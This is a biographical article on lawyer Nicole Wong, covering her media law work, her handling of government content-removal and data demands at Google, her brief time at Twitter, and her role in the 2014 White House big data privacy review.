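# Nicole Wong: her career at Google, at Twitter and as US deputy chief technology officer

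## Training and early practice in media and internet law

Nicole Wong is an American lawyer who works on media, internet and privacy law. She began by representing newspapers and broadcasters in the San Francisco Bay Area, continued to represent them as they moved online in the 1990s, and later held senior legal posts at Google and Twitter. In 2013 and 2014 she was deputy chief technology officer of the United States. Since then she has advised companies and served on the boards of non-profit organisations.

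| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| From about 1995 | Steinhart & Falconer, a San Francisco law firm | Associate |
| 1997–2000 | Perkins Coie, a Seattle-based law firm | Associate |
| 2000–2004 | Perkins Coie | Partner |
| 2004–2011 | Google | Senior compliance counsel, soon renamed product counsel; later vice president and deputy general counsel |
| 2012–2013 | Twitter | Legal director for products |
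| 2013–2014 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Deputy US chief technology officer |
| After 2014 | Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy; Wellesley College | Senior adviser; visiting professor |

The later dates come from news reports of the time. TechCrunch reported Wong's appointment at Twitter on 12 November 2012, and the Washington Post reported her arrival at the White House on 20 June 2013 and her departure in August 2014. The dates for her years at Google come from *Dale Minami Public Interest Fellowship Dinner Honors Nicole Wong* (Tamura-Sato, 2015), an account of an alumni award from her law school. Wong took about a year and a half off between Google and Twitter.

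An associate at a law firm is a lawyer on salary, while a partner has a say in running the firm and usually owns part of it. In an American company, "counsel" means a staff lawyer. The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer, and a deputy general counsel ranks just below. Wong's post as deputy general counsel at Google covered products and regulation. "Vice president" is a management rank that people can hold without being lawyers.

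Google first hired Wong as "senior compliance counsel", a lawyer who checks that a company is obeying the rules. She and her colleagues immediately changed the title to "product counsel" because, as she told the journalist Kara Swisher in Recode's *Full Q&A* (2018), "nobody invites the compliance guy to the meeting". A product counsel works with engineers while they are still designing a product and can suggest a lawful way to build it. Her job at Twitter was similar, as the company wanted her to build up its team of product lawyers.

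As deputy US chief technology officer, Wong was a policy adviser on the internet, privacy and innovation. She worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, under Todd Park, then the US chief technology officer. The title is the most misleading of those she held, because the post does not involve running the government's computers.

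### Law and journalism at Berkeley

Wong wanted to be a journalist from the sixth grade. She earned a bachelor's degree in American studies from Georgetown University in 1990, then applied only to law schools that offered a joint degree in law and journalism. She received a law degree and a master's in journalism from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1995. During her training she interned at the *Anchorage Daily News* in Alaska, where, she told Recode, she "did bear stories". By the end of her training she had decided that law suited her better than journalism.

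The two degrees complement each other. A media lawyer has to judge how a reporter learned something and whether the evidence for it will stand up, and experience as a reporter helps with both. In Media Law Resource Center's *Ten Questions to a Media Lawyer*, a practitioner said that a background in journalism had helped some colleagues enter the field. The lawyer gave at least as much weight to ordinary litigation skills, because invoking the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, is not enough to win these cases.

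At Berkeley, Wong also co-founded the Asian Law Journal and was its first editor-in-chief, a role that Tamura-Sato dates to 1992–95. The founders needed more than a year to get into print. *The New York Times* reported their plan in January 1993, and the first issue came out that October as a joint publication with the *California Law Review*. The journal published its first separate issue in May 1994 and took the name Asian American Law Journal in 2007. It covers the legal concerns of Asian American communities and is still one of only two American law journals to do so. From 1996 to 1998, Wong sat on the board of governors of the National Asian Pacific American Bar Association.

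### Working for newspapers and broadcasters

After graduating, Wong joined Steinhart & Falconer and practised First Amendment law for newspapers, television stations and radio stations in the Bay Area.

Much of a media lawyer's work for a publisher happens before publication. In a pre-publication review, the lawyer reads the draft of a story, picks out each statement that could damage someone, and asks what supports it. The lawyer also considers whether the statement is an opinion or a claim of fact, which a court can find false, and whether the person is a public figure. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, so the publisher's legal risk is lower. The lawyer may then suggest different wording or another telephone call, but rarely suggests that the editor drop the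 story. Ballard Spahr's *Lynn Oberlander*, a profile of a present-day media lawyer, lists pre-publication review alongside advice on newsgathering and on requests for government records. BCLP's *Media and First Amendment* also lists advertisement clearance and access to court files.

The rest of the work is in court, which is the part Wong described to Recode. Many of her cases were small ones in which a newspaper wanted to get into a courtroom or see public records. Some were defamation suits. Others concerned the reporter's privilege, a journalist's limited right to refuse to identify a source or hand over notes.

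The case she picked out concerned an execution at San Quentin prison, from which the authorities had shut out the *San Francisco Examiner*, an afternoon newspaper. The argument for letting the paper in was that morning papers had already gone to press by the time of an overnight execution, so without an afternoon paper nobody would read about it that day. Wong put California's first execution of the period in "I think, 1994", but the state carried it out in April 1992, while she was still a student, and held none in 1994 or 1995. If she worked on the case after qualifying, it must have concerned an execution in 1996 or later.

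Outside her work for clients, Wong was a member in 1997 and 1998 of San Francisco's Sunshine Task Force, a city body concerned with public access to local government meetings and documents.

### Internet clients at Perkins Coie

Wong's newspaper clients began to publish online in the mid-1990s, and she and the partner she worked for moved into internet work with them. In 1997 they began to take on clients that existed only on the internet. Yahoo was one of the first, and others were Netscape, which made the best-known web browser of the time, the email service Hotmail, and Silicon Investor, a discussion site for people who traded shares.

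These companies needed the same legal help as the newspapers, but most did not know it. Yahoo had two lawyers when the work began, neither with any background in a publisher's rights and duties. Wong recalled that many people starting internet businesses thought of themselves as software developers. Much of her early work was persuading them that a message board was more than software, and that whoever ran one had responsibilities to the people who wrote on it and read it. She also kept her older clients. San Francisco Press Club's *Google attorney joins CFAC's board* lists the Hearst Corporation, McClatchy, the *Los Angeles Times* and Disney among her clients at Perkins Coie, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Yahoo.

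Wong was an associate at Perkins Coie from 1997 and a partner from 2000, but some biographies make her a partner from the start. Albright Stonebridge Group's *Nicole Wong* calls her a partner "from 1997 to 2004". DGA Group's *Nicole Wong* repeats the claim in nearly the same words, but DGA is Albright Stonebridge's parent, so the two pages are not independent sources. The law firm's own press release announcing her election, "Perkins Coie Elects Nicole Wong New Partner", is dated 25 August 2000, and a partnership in 1997 would have come only two years after law school. The biographies probably apply her last title at the firm to all seven years there. Short accounts of her time at Google make a similar mistake when they call her deputy general counsel from 2004. She had that title by June 2007, when the *San Jose Mercury News* used it in a headline, but she did not start with it.

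The promotion came while the firm was expanding fast in this field. It added eight lawyers to its internet and technology practice in Los Angeles in the first four months of 2000 (Scott, 2000, *Perkins Coie Adds Six to L.A. Offices Technology Group*).

The boom gave rise to the legal audit of websites. Wong and James Brelsford wrote a paper for Perkins Coie, *Conducting Web Site Legal Audits: A U.S. Perspective*, dated 8 April 1999. In the usual procedure, as described in another firm's newsletter, Holland & Knight's *The Website Audit* (2002), an experienced internet lawyer goes through the client's site and then writes a report on its actual and possible legal problems. This is close to pre-publication review, except that the site is already public and keeps changing, and its owner may never have published anything before. Journal of Accountancy's *Avoid Web Site Legal Risks* (1999) calls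 what such owners were doing "cyberpublishing", and its checklist begins with registering the site's domain name. The writer also pointed to the shortage of precedent, which gave owners a reason to pay for a lawyer's judgment.

### Intermediary liability and the French case against Yahoo

Intermediary liability concerns how far a company that hosts or links to material is legally responsible for what its users post. A newspaper chooses what it prints, including readers' letters, and is responsible for it, but a message board carries thousands of posts that nobody at the company running it has read.

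American courts at first disagreed about whether online services were liable for what their users wrote. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop, which is not liable for a libel it does not know about. In 1995 a New York state court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, because Prodigy screened users' posts. A company that moderated its boards therefore faced a greater risk of liability than one that did not. Congress removed this disincentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content supplied by somebody else, even if the service moderates. Section 230 does not shield services from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. A 1998 law protects hosts from copyright claims if they remove infringing material once the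 owner has notified them.

None of this bound courts abroad. In 2000 two French organisations, the anti-racist group LICRA and the Union of Jewish Students of France, sued Yahoo in Paris because users of its American auction site were offering Nazi memorabilia. French criminal law forbids the public display of Nazi insignia, and anyone in France could open the pages. On 22 May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to take every measure needed to make it impossible for people in France to reach the auctions or any other pages that defended Nazism or denied its crimes.

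Yahoo replied that this could not be done, since a website's operator did not know where its visitors were. The judge asked three technical experts, among them Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. They estimated that about 70% of users in France could be identified from their internet addresses. Customers of some large providers were the main difficulty, because their traffic reached the web through another country. If Yahoo also asked users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, the share might approach 90%. That well-known figure assumed that people would answer honestly, and Cerf had reservations about asking them at all. Ben Laurie, another of the three, later said publicly that users could easily get round the whole arrangement.

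The judge found the estimate sufficient. He also observed that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, which meant it had some idea where they were. On 20 November 2000 he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. In January 2001 Yahoo barred items associated with hate groups from its auctions everywhere, but denied that the French order was the reason.

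Yahoo had meanwhile asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable, and in November 2001 Judge Jeremy Fogel did so, relying on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. Anyone in the United States may lawfully offer a Nazi flag for sale, so the two countries disagreed about whether a user's listing was unlawful at all, not only about who was responsible for it. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit in 2006 without a majority on the constitutional question, leaving the conflict unresolved. Country-level blocking outlasted the case. It hides an item from users whose internet addresses place them in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere, and Google later used it under Wong.

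Yahoo was one of Wong's clients, but that does not show that she represented the company in this case. Lawyers in her field now had to follow problems of this kind.

### The handbook, teaching and the move to Google

Wong edited the *Electronic Media and Privacy Law Handbook* with two colleagues at the firm (Wong, Silvers and Opsahl, 2003). According to the preface, it began in 1996 as a record of the "handful of cases" that had helped them find their way. By November 2003 it summarised more than 300 cases, as well as state and federal statutes and industry initiatives, which gives a good idea of how far that field had spread.

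Wong and her colleagues sorted the law into eight areas. Four were already familiar to newspaper lawyers: defamation, the regulation of content and speech, copyright, and trademark. The other four, confidential information, electronic contracts, privacy and data collection, and marketing, had more to do with websites' ability to do business with their readers and watch them as they read. The preface is enthusiastic about the internet, which the editors called "intrinsically libertarian and democratic", but it also describes the tracking of people's browsing and purchases as a threat to privacy. The editors meant the book as a quick reference for practitioners and scholars, not a complete statement of the law.

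By then Wong was also teaching part-time as an adjunct, giving courses on the First Amendment and on internet law and policy at Berkeley, Stanford University and the University of San Francisco. The earliest years on record for her teaching are 1997 and 1999. There were few settled cases to teach at the time, and she was advising some of the companies likely to be involved in later ones.

In her legal practice, Wong most liked helping clients build their products. As she explained to Recode, a law firm can advise on a product but has no say in its design or in what responsibility the business will accept for it. To have that say, she had to work inside a company, and in 2004 she left Perkins Coie for Google, which then had about 1,100 employees.

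## Google: answering governments' demands over content and user data

Wong had risen from product counsel to associate general counsel at Google by March 2006. The biography attached to her testimony to a House subcommittee that June, *Making the Internet Safe for Kids* (2006), gives her full title as associate general counsel for products and intellectual property. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's summary of the hearing also calls her chief privacy officer, but this is probably a mistake because the biography doesn't list that title. She was deputy general counsel by the following summer and also a vice president by March 2010.

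Much of her work at Google concerned foreign governments. The company operated in more than 150 countries, and anyone could publish on its video site YouTube, blogging site Blogger or social network Orkut. In the two years or so to November 2008, 24 countries blocked at least one Google service to some degree. That figure comes from the main account of Wong's work there, the *New York Times Magazine* article *Google's Gatekeepers* (2008). Jeffrey Rosen, the law professor who wrote it, spent several days with her and her colleagues.

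### Handling a removal demand

Most complaints about YouTube videos never reached Wong. When a user flagged a video, a reviewer left it up, took it down or passed it to someone more senior. The hardest complaints, and demands from foreign governments, could end up at Google's headquarters with Wong, general counsel Kent Walker and Andrew McLaughlin, who ran global public policy.

When a government objected to content on YouTube, Wong's team first had to find out which videos were at issue. This was often difficult, because a court could order a country's telecoms companies to block all of YouTube without telling Google anything. The team then had the videos translated and checked each one against YouTube's rules and the country's law. If a video broke YouTube's rules, for instance by containing hate speech, Google removed it worldwide. If it clearly broke only the local law, Google blocked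 it in that country. If it broke neither, Google tried to keep it up.

Google had separate national sites for web search and applied each country's law to that country's site. In her Senate testimony of May 2008, *Testimony of Nicole Wong*, Wong gave Germany as an example: Google removed Nazi material from Google.de when it learned of it, but German law did not affect Google.com. The exception was images of child sexual abuse, which Google removed everywhere and reported to the authorities.

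The last step was to disclose the legal request behind a removal. When Google removed a search result because of such a request, it sent the request, if the law allowed, to Chilling Effects, a public archive run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several universities. Google then put a link to the archived request where the result had been. Wong described this practice to the Senate for search results and did not mention an equivalent for videos.

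Country-level blocking was a compromise, defended on the grounds that governments acting alone usually blocked far more. In early 2008 a Pakistani internet provider, ordered to block YouTube in Pakistan, accidentally cut off users around the world for several hours. Indonesia blocked the whole site that year because of *Fitna*, an anti-Islamic film by the Dutch politician Geert Wilders, whom Wong called Danish in her testimony. The block also shut out dozens of videos in which Indonesians criticised the film. After Indonesian providers began to lift the block, Google blocked *Fitna* in Indonesia, where it was probably illegal, and left it up elsewhere.

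### Thailand and Turkey

Thailand blocked YouTube over videos that insulted its king. An official sent Wong a list of 20 videos that Google would have to remove before the government lifted the block. Rosen dates the dispute to late 2006, while Wong's testimony lists Thailand among the countries that had blocked YouTube since 2007.

The 20 videos were of three kinds. Some were sexually explicit or hateful and broke YouTube's rules. Others ridiculed the king, for example by showing him with his feet on his head. This was lawful in the United States but a crime under Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which bans insulting the king. The rest criticised that law. They offended the government but did not seem to be illegal. After a long debate with Walker and McLaughlin, Wong decided to block the clearly illegal videos for users in Thailand and to leave up those that criticised the law. The Thai government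 apparently accepted this.

Wong respected the lèse-majesté law on the grounds that it had broad democratic support. This is hard to check in a country where people can go to prison for criticising the king.

The Turkish dispute began in March 2007, when Wong learned that YouTube's traffic from Turkey had collapsed. A judge had ordered the country's telecoms companies to block the site because of videos insulting Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Turkish officials had not contacted Google, apparently because they did not know it owned YouTube. Wong and her colleagues eventually traced the block to a parody news broadcast, posted by Greek football fans, which announced that Atatürk was gay. Users had already taken it down.

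Turkish prosecutors then objected to dozens of other videos, including recruitment films for Kurdish militias. Wong recalled looking at 67 of them at home in one night. McLaughlin wanted to protect as much speech as possible, while Walker worried about the dozen or so people in Google's Turkish office. Wong chose country-level blocking for the videos that clearly broke Turkish law, and the judges restored access to YouTube for a time.

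In June 2008 a Turkish prosecutor demanded that Google block the videos worldwide, to protect Turks living abroad. Google refused, arguing that one government should not set the limits of speech for everybody, so Turkey kept blocking all of YouTube. In March 2010 Wong told Congress that the block had lasted two years. Country-level blocking had worked in Thailand because the government cared mainly about what people in Thailand could see, but it could not satisfy a prosecutor who wanted to control what people saw in other countries.

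### Cases at the edge of the rules

Google decided some demands more by its own rules than by local law. In 2006 protesters at a Google office in India demanded that the company remove material on Orkut that criticised Shiv Sena, a Hindu nationalist party. Wong removed a group devoted to attacking Shivaji, a historical king whom the party's supporters revere, because Orkut's terms banned attacks on a religion. She kept another group that criticised only the party. She told Rosen that when material was "on the edge", "you might push a country a little bit".

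In May 2008 the staff of US Senator Joseph Lieberman asked Google to remove dozens of videos that he described as jihadist. Wong and her colleagues watched them one by one and removed only those that broke YouTube's guidelines. Lieberman then demanded that Google remove everything produced by Islamist terrorist organisations, including videos without violence or hate speech, which were lawful in the United States. Google refused, but in September YouTube changed its guidelines to forbid videos "intended to incite violence". Lieberman's demands may therefore have had more effect on the rules than on the disputed videos.

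### "The Decider" and its critics

Wong's colleagues jokingly called her "the Decider", after President George W. Bush's description of himself. She told Rosen that her job was to make a "best guess" at what would let Google's products move forward in a country. She considered this "more an enabling role" and did not see herself as a judge or an editor. She summed up her mandate as "Be everywhere, get arrested nowhere and thrive in as many places as possible." By then some Google employees had been detained abroad, though none had been arrested.

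Rosen thought Wong and her colleagues arguably had more influence over online expression than anyone else in the world. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had been a visiting scholar at Google, told Rosen that to love Google "you have to be a little bit of a monarchist". Users had to trust a few people they had not chosen and could not remove. Wu thought Google behaved well at the time because its business depended on trust, but that this might not last.

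Michelle Malkin, a conservative columnist, complained about how YouTube treated individual users. In 2006 YouTube removed her two-minute film about violence by Islamists, citing "inappropriate content", and did not reply when she asked why. It also deleted her video appealing against the decision. A YouTube spokesman told Rosen that the original removal was routine and that nobody senior had reviewed it. The case is therefore little evidence of Wong's judgement, but it does show how few decisions got the attention she gave to the Turkish videos. YouTube rarely explained removals, and few users contested them.

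Rosen asked Wong whether the Decider model could work in the long term and was surprised when she said no. She called it "an inconsistent model" because the internet was big and Google was not the only company making decisions. She and her colleagues would have liked more countries to adopt American free-speech law. Failing that, they wanted each country to set up an accountable body to tell companies what to restrict. McLaughlin gave the example of Germany, where a state agency compiled a list of illegal sites and an industry body passed it to Google. Rosen pointed out that such bodies might protect much less speech than Google's lawyers did. These bodies would address Wu's complaint about accountability, but in a country like Turkey they could easily make the censorship worse.

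From about the end of 2006, Google also met other companies, human rights groups, investors and academics to write a voluntary code of common standards, and in October 2008 they launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Its members promise to protect users' privacy and to limit the effect of government restrictions on speech. The companies hoped to resist demands more effectively together, and hoped there would at least be a record when they had to give way.

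### The Justice Department's request for search records

Wu worried most that Google might one day let governments use what it knew about people's searches, emails and documents. In 2006 the company went to court over a request for search records, though the government did not want to identify anyone.

The Justice Department was defending the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 law against commercial websites that exposed minors to sexual material. The American Civil Liberties Union had challenged the law under the First Amendment. In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a trial, where the government would have to answer the argument that filtering software could protect children while restricting speech less. To get data for a study of filters, the government subpoenaed Google, AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft. According to the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion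 to Compel Compliance* (2006), the other three companies appeared to be handing over data. Google objected, and the government reduced its request several times.

| Stage | Web addresses | Search queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original subpoena | All in Google's index on 31 July 2005 | All entered in June and July 2005 |
| After negotiation | A random sample of one million | All entered in one week |
| Court hearing, 14 March 2006 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
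| Judge's order, 17 March 2006 | 50,000 | None |

Google mainly argued that the data would not lead to evidence usable at the trial and that producing it would overburden a company that was not a party to the case. Judge James Ware criticised the government for explaining so little about its study. He gave it the benefit of the doubt on the web addresses, partly because the request had become so small, but refused to order Google to hand over any queries. JURIST's *Federal judge disinclined to grant DOJ access to Google search terms* (2006) reported that he had said at the hearing that users might think the government was watching how they used the web. In his order, he listed users' interests as the court's own concern, separate from Google's two main objections.

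Wong announced the result in a post on Google's blog, *Judge tells DoJ "No" on search queries* (2006), and called it "a clear victory". Some newspapers had called it a win for the government after the hearing, according to TeachPrivacy's *Google Subpoena and Privacy Case* (2006). Wong was right about the queries. She conceded that privacy was "not the most significant legal issue", because the government had asked only for the text of searches, without names or computer addresses, though text alone can identify people who search for their own names. Wong is known to have explained the case to the public, but not to have argued it or planned the defence.

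Google did not resist most requests for data. Three months later Wong told the House subcommittee that the company answered thousands of requests from law enforcement each year and had a legal team dedicated to them. It also preserved records in several hundred cases a year, for 90 days at a time, while investigators obtained the legal papers they needed.

### Google in China

In 2006 Google launched Google.cn, a search engine that left out results the Chinese authorities had forbidden. Google.com had been widely blocked and interfered with in China for several years, and the company hoped a filtered site would be more reliable.

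Wong defended this decision before the Senate in May 2008. Senior managers had discussed it for more than a year, she said, and had concluded that Google.cn would make a "meaningful - though imperfect - contribution" to access to information. She believed people in China could reach more foreign material through it than through its competitors. Google also told Google.cn users when it had left out results. No search engine in China had done this before, and Baidu, its larger Chinese rival, had since adopted the practice. Users who wanted unfiltered results could follow a link to Google.com when the government was not blocking it.

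By March 2010 Google had changed its mind. In *The Google Predicament* (2010), the record of a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, Wong said that in mid-December 2009 Google had detected a sophisticated attack from China on its systems, targeting Gmail accounts. The attack failed in its main aim, but the investigation found that outsiders had separately got into the accounts of dozens of Gmail users who campaigned for human rights in China, probably by tricking them or infecting their computers. She also said that censorship in China had measurably increased over the previous year. For these reasons Google would "no longer feel comfortable censoring our search results in China".

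The increase in censorship is more relevant to her earlier argument than the hacking is. In 2008 she had justified Google.cn by saying that Google's presence had led to more freedom of expression. That justification was much weaker if China was becoming more restrictive anyway. In her opening statement she did not say that the original decision had been wrong, but Representative Chris Smith told the same hearing that the theory behind it had "proven mistaken".

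At a Senate hearing on 2 March 2010, Wong said Google had no timetable for ending its filtering of search results in China, according to AFP's *Google firm on China censoring, but no timetable set* (2010). On 10 March she told the House committee that Google was prepared to "shutter our .cn operation and leave the country", AFP reported. Google was still filtering results when she testified, and Representative Dana Rohrabacher complained that it had announced a change without making one. Later that month Google moved its Chinese search engine out of mainland China.

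### Testimony and proposals

Biographies of Wong credit her with four or five appearances before Congress. The records show six, of which five were for Google.

| Date | Committee | Subject | Appearing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2000 | House Judiciary subcommittee | Searches by government and the internet | Perkins Coie |
| 27 June 2006 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Child safety online | Google |
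| 20 May 2008 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Internet freedom | Google |
| 18 June 2009 | Two House Energy and Commerce subcommittees | Behavioural advertising | Google |
| 2 March 2010 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Internet freedom | Google |
| 10 March 2010 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Internet policy, trade and security | Google |

The earliest record, *Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2000), lists her as an "executive director" of Perkins Coie, although she was still an associate there. Rosen was another witness. The 2009 hearing concerned advertisements chosen based on the web pages a person has visited. Google had begun testing them that March, as Chavez explained in *Online advertising and user choice* (2009). Wong did not answer the written questions that members sent afterwards, according to the official record, *Behavioral Advertising* (2012). Benton's *China, the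 Internet, and Google* (2010) lists her as an unconfirmed witness for a Congressional-Executive Commission on China hearing on 1 March 2010, but the commission postponed it. Her colleague Alan Davidson spoke for Google when it took place on 24 March.

At the internet freedom hearings, Wong asked the US government to do more against censorship abroad. In 2008, most of her proposals concerned human rights treaties. She wanted the United States to press about 30 more countries, including China, to join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression, and to help people bring complaints under it. She also suggested an ambassador for internet freedom and wanted officials to consider internet censorship when awarding foreign aid, before finally turning to trade.

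In 2010 Wong gave trade much more prominence. She told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that censorship favoured domestic companies over foreign ones and hurt any business that used the internet to reach customers, so it belonged in trade negotiations. *Google's Plan for Promoting Internet Openness* (2010) quotes her telling reporters after the Senate hearing that taking a complaint to the World Trade Organization was "well worth consideration". She also asked that the United States make internet openness a major part of its foreign policy, that governments publish their demands for censorship and user data, and that Congress pay for tools and training to help people use the internet safely. The trade argument served Google's commercial interests, since the company was competing with Baidu, but it also gave American officials a reason to act that did not depend on the other country's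 respect for human rights.

Wong also urged more companies to join the GNI. She told the committee that a company on its own depended on finding someone reasonable in the foreign government, whereas several could refuse a demand as "a united front". Google also assessed a country's censorship and surveillance laws before putting staff there.

At the Senate hearing, Senator Dick Durbin complained that no other company had joined the GNI since Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it (Tessler, 2010, *Google still considering how to proceed in China*). The founders also disagreed about China. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said his company would stay there and reportedly called Google's decision irrational. Wong said she was "very puzzled" because this did not match three years of conversations within the GNI. Durbin planned a bill with civil or criminal penalties for internet companies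 that failed to take reasonable steps to protect human rights.

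## Twitter and the White House: product law and the 2014 big data review

Wong left Google in 2011 and joined Twitter on 12 November 2012 as its legal director for products, in charge of the company's product counsel. Twitter's general counsel, Alex Macgillivray, had worked with her at Google, according to The Next Web's *Twitter snags former Google Deputy General Counsel Nicole Wong for legal team* (2012). Reason's *President Obama to Appoint Twitter's Legal Director as White House Chief Privacy* reported that her team at Google had checked products before launch for privacy, copyright and removal requests. The checks at Twitter were probably much the same.

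Wong stayed at Twitter for only seven months, and no public account connects her with a particular product, lawsuit or removal demand there. On 19 June 2013 she thanked her colleagues in a tweet for "a short but sweet flight", and The Register reproduced the tweet in *'The Decider' quits Twitter to become White House deputy CTO* (2013).

### An adviser with a misleading label

The White House confirmed the next day that Wong was its new deputy US chief technology officer. Newspapers had begun to publish Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) two weeks earlier, but the plan to hire her was older. ITIF (2013), a technology policy think tank, had welcomed her "anticipated selection" on 7 May, about a month before the first disclosures. Government Executive's *The Most Important Person Entering Government You've Never Heard Of* (2013) nonetheless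 presented her appointment as part of an effort to reassure the public about privacy.

The press called Wong the first White House "chief privacy officer". A chief privacy officer is usually responsible for how an organisation handles personal data and can object to a project before it goes ahead. Wong had no such authority over federal agencies, including the NSA. She advised Todd Park, and the news report *Twitter exec joining White House tech office* (2013) mentioned the subjects she would cover but no powers. Rick Weiss, the spokesman for OSTP, her White House office, told Government Executive that the label did not fully describe her role, but he would not say much about what she would do.

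Andrew McLaughlin, who had debated the Thai and Turkish videos with Wong at Google, had since been a deputy chief technology officer himself. He said the job was behind the scenes but could be influential, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

Wong did not seem to want the powers that the label implied. In her first public speech in office, at an IAPP event in Washington, she suggested that a privacy "czar" directing the whole government might not be the best solution. She preferred to put privacy specialists inside the agencies. In 2016 President Obama created a Federal Privacy Council to coordinate agencies' work, which was closer to her approach than to a czar. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained in *Big Data and the Future of Privacy* that the council could not enforce the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records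 about individuals.

### The president's request

On 17 January 2014 Obama gave a speech at the Justice Department on reforming the interception of communications. In the speech he also asked his counselor, John Podesta, to lead a study of big data in government and business. Podesta's group used the term for data too large, varied or fast-moving for ordinary methods to handle.

The study was separate from the intelligence reforms, which Obama left to his national security team. Podesta worked instead with the secretaries of commerce and energy and the president's science and economic advisers. He said in *Protecting Privacy in a Big Data World* that the challenges were not unique to the intelligence agencies. The Washington Post (2014) quoted a statement calling the two efforts "complementary".

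Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that many people had taken the 2014 big data review for a distraction, a gesture to privacy advocates or a warning to technology companies, according to TechPresident. When the report came out, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that it left out the NSA's use of big data to spy on Americans. The complaint was fair, since the review's survey found that people were most wary of intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

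### Workshops, comments and a survey

In February, Wong announced three public events that OSTP would co-host with universities (Wong, 2014, *Privacy Workshop to Explore "Big Data" Opportunities, Challenges*). The first, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 3 March, dealt with technical ways to protect privacy. The second, at New York University on 17 March, covered social and ethical questions, and the third, at Berkeley on 1 April, values and governance.

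According to the programmes, Wong moderated an open discussion in New York with danah boyd of the Data & Society Research Institute, then gave a keynote speech at the public session. At Berkeley she gave one of the two welcoming addresses. The MIT programme does not list her.

On 4 March OSTP also published a request for comment with five questions, including whether existing policy was adequate and whether the rules for government and business should differ. Privacy groups had petitioned for a public comment round less than a month earlier, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*. OSTP received 76 responses by 4 April.

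The White House also put a short survey on its website, and 24,092 people answered it in four weeks. More than 80% were very concerned about ensuring that data practices had proper transparency and oversight. The collection of location data worried respondents least, but 61% were still "very much concerned" about it. Majorities said they trusted intelligence and law enforcement agencies "not at all", but most were fairly trusting of doctors, lawyers and universities. The White House acknowledged that these figures do not measure American opinion, because the respondents had chosen to take part.

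Podesta's group also briefed hundreds of people, including data brokers, civil rights groups, foreign privacy regulators and the intelligence agencies. Wong's only documented roles in the consultation are in the announcement and at the two later workshops. Her office issued the request for comment, which fell within her subjects, but there is no record that she ran either the request or the survey.

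### Six recommendations

The review's report, *Big Data* (Executive Office of the President, 2014), came out on 1 May, 104 days after the speech. It made six priority recommendations.

| Subject | Recommendation | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer privacy | Consult the public on how the administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights applies to big data, then draft a law | Commerce Department, then Congress |
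| Data breaches | Set one national standard for reporting breaches, in place of 47 state laws | Congress |
| Foreigners' privacy | Apply the Privacy Act to people who are not US persons where practicable, or adopt equivalent policies | Office of Management and Budget, with other agencies |
| Student data | Ensure that data collected in schools serves educational purposes, and look at modernising two privacy laws | Federal government |
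| Discrimination | Build the expertise to detect discriminatory uses of data, and plan how to investigate them | Civil rights and consumer protection agencies |
| Email privacy | Amend the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 to protect online content as well as physical papers | Congress |

Many of these proposals were already administration policy, as the law firm WilmerHale observed in *White House "Big Data" Report Calls for New Privacy, Data Breach Legislation*. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of seven principles, had found no support in Congress since 2012, according to Time. The Commerce Department held its consultation in the summer of 2014, and the White House published a draft bill in February 2015, but Congress never voted on it. Later attempts at a general privacy law also failed, and the United States still had none at the end of 2025.

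The breach proposal looked more promising. By early February 2015 members had introduced bills in both houses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015). Nextgov's *More data, more promise, more questions* (2015) reported that Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, was confident of support from both parties. Consumer groups were less keen. EFF thought the administration's proposal was weaker than the California law it would have overridden, and Consumer Federation of America's *New Administration Report on "Big Data" Is a Good Start* (2014) raised a similar worry about state laws in general. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no single standard and the last few states had adopted their own laws, so companies had more sets of rules to follow than in 2014.

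Email reform came closest to passing Congress. The 1986 law let investigators obtain some emails without a warrant, including those more than 180 days old. In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419–0 to require a warrant, but the Senate did not pass the bill, and the 180-day distinction was still in the statute in 2025. In practice, large email providers generally insisted on a warrant, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 2010 that the Constitution required one.

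Congress partly acted on the recommendation about foreigners' privacy. The Judicial Redress Act of 2015, which Obama signed in February 2016, lets citizens of approved countries, mostly in the European Union, sue over some misuses of their records by US agencies. The law is much narrower than the recommendation, which covered people of any nationality.

The White House was preparing a bill on student data in February 2015, according to Akin Gump's *White House Releases Data Privacy Reports* (2015). Members of Congress introduced one that year, but it did not become law. Several states passed their own laws, beginning with California in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission revised its rules on children's online privacy in 2025 but left out proposed provisions on technology in schools.

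### The finding on discrimination

The report's main new contribution was its warning about civil rights. Podesta and the other signatories wrote that data analysis could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health, education and the marketplace.

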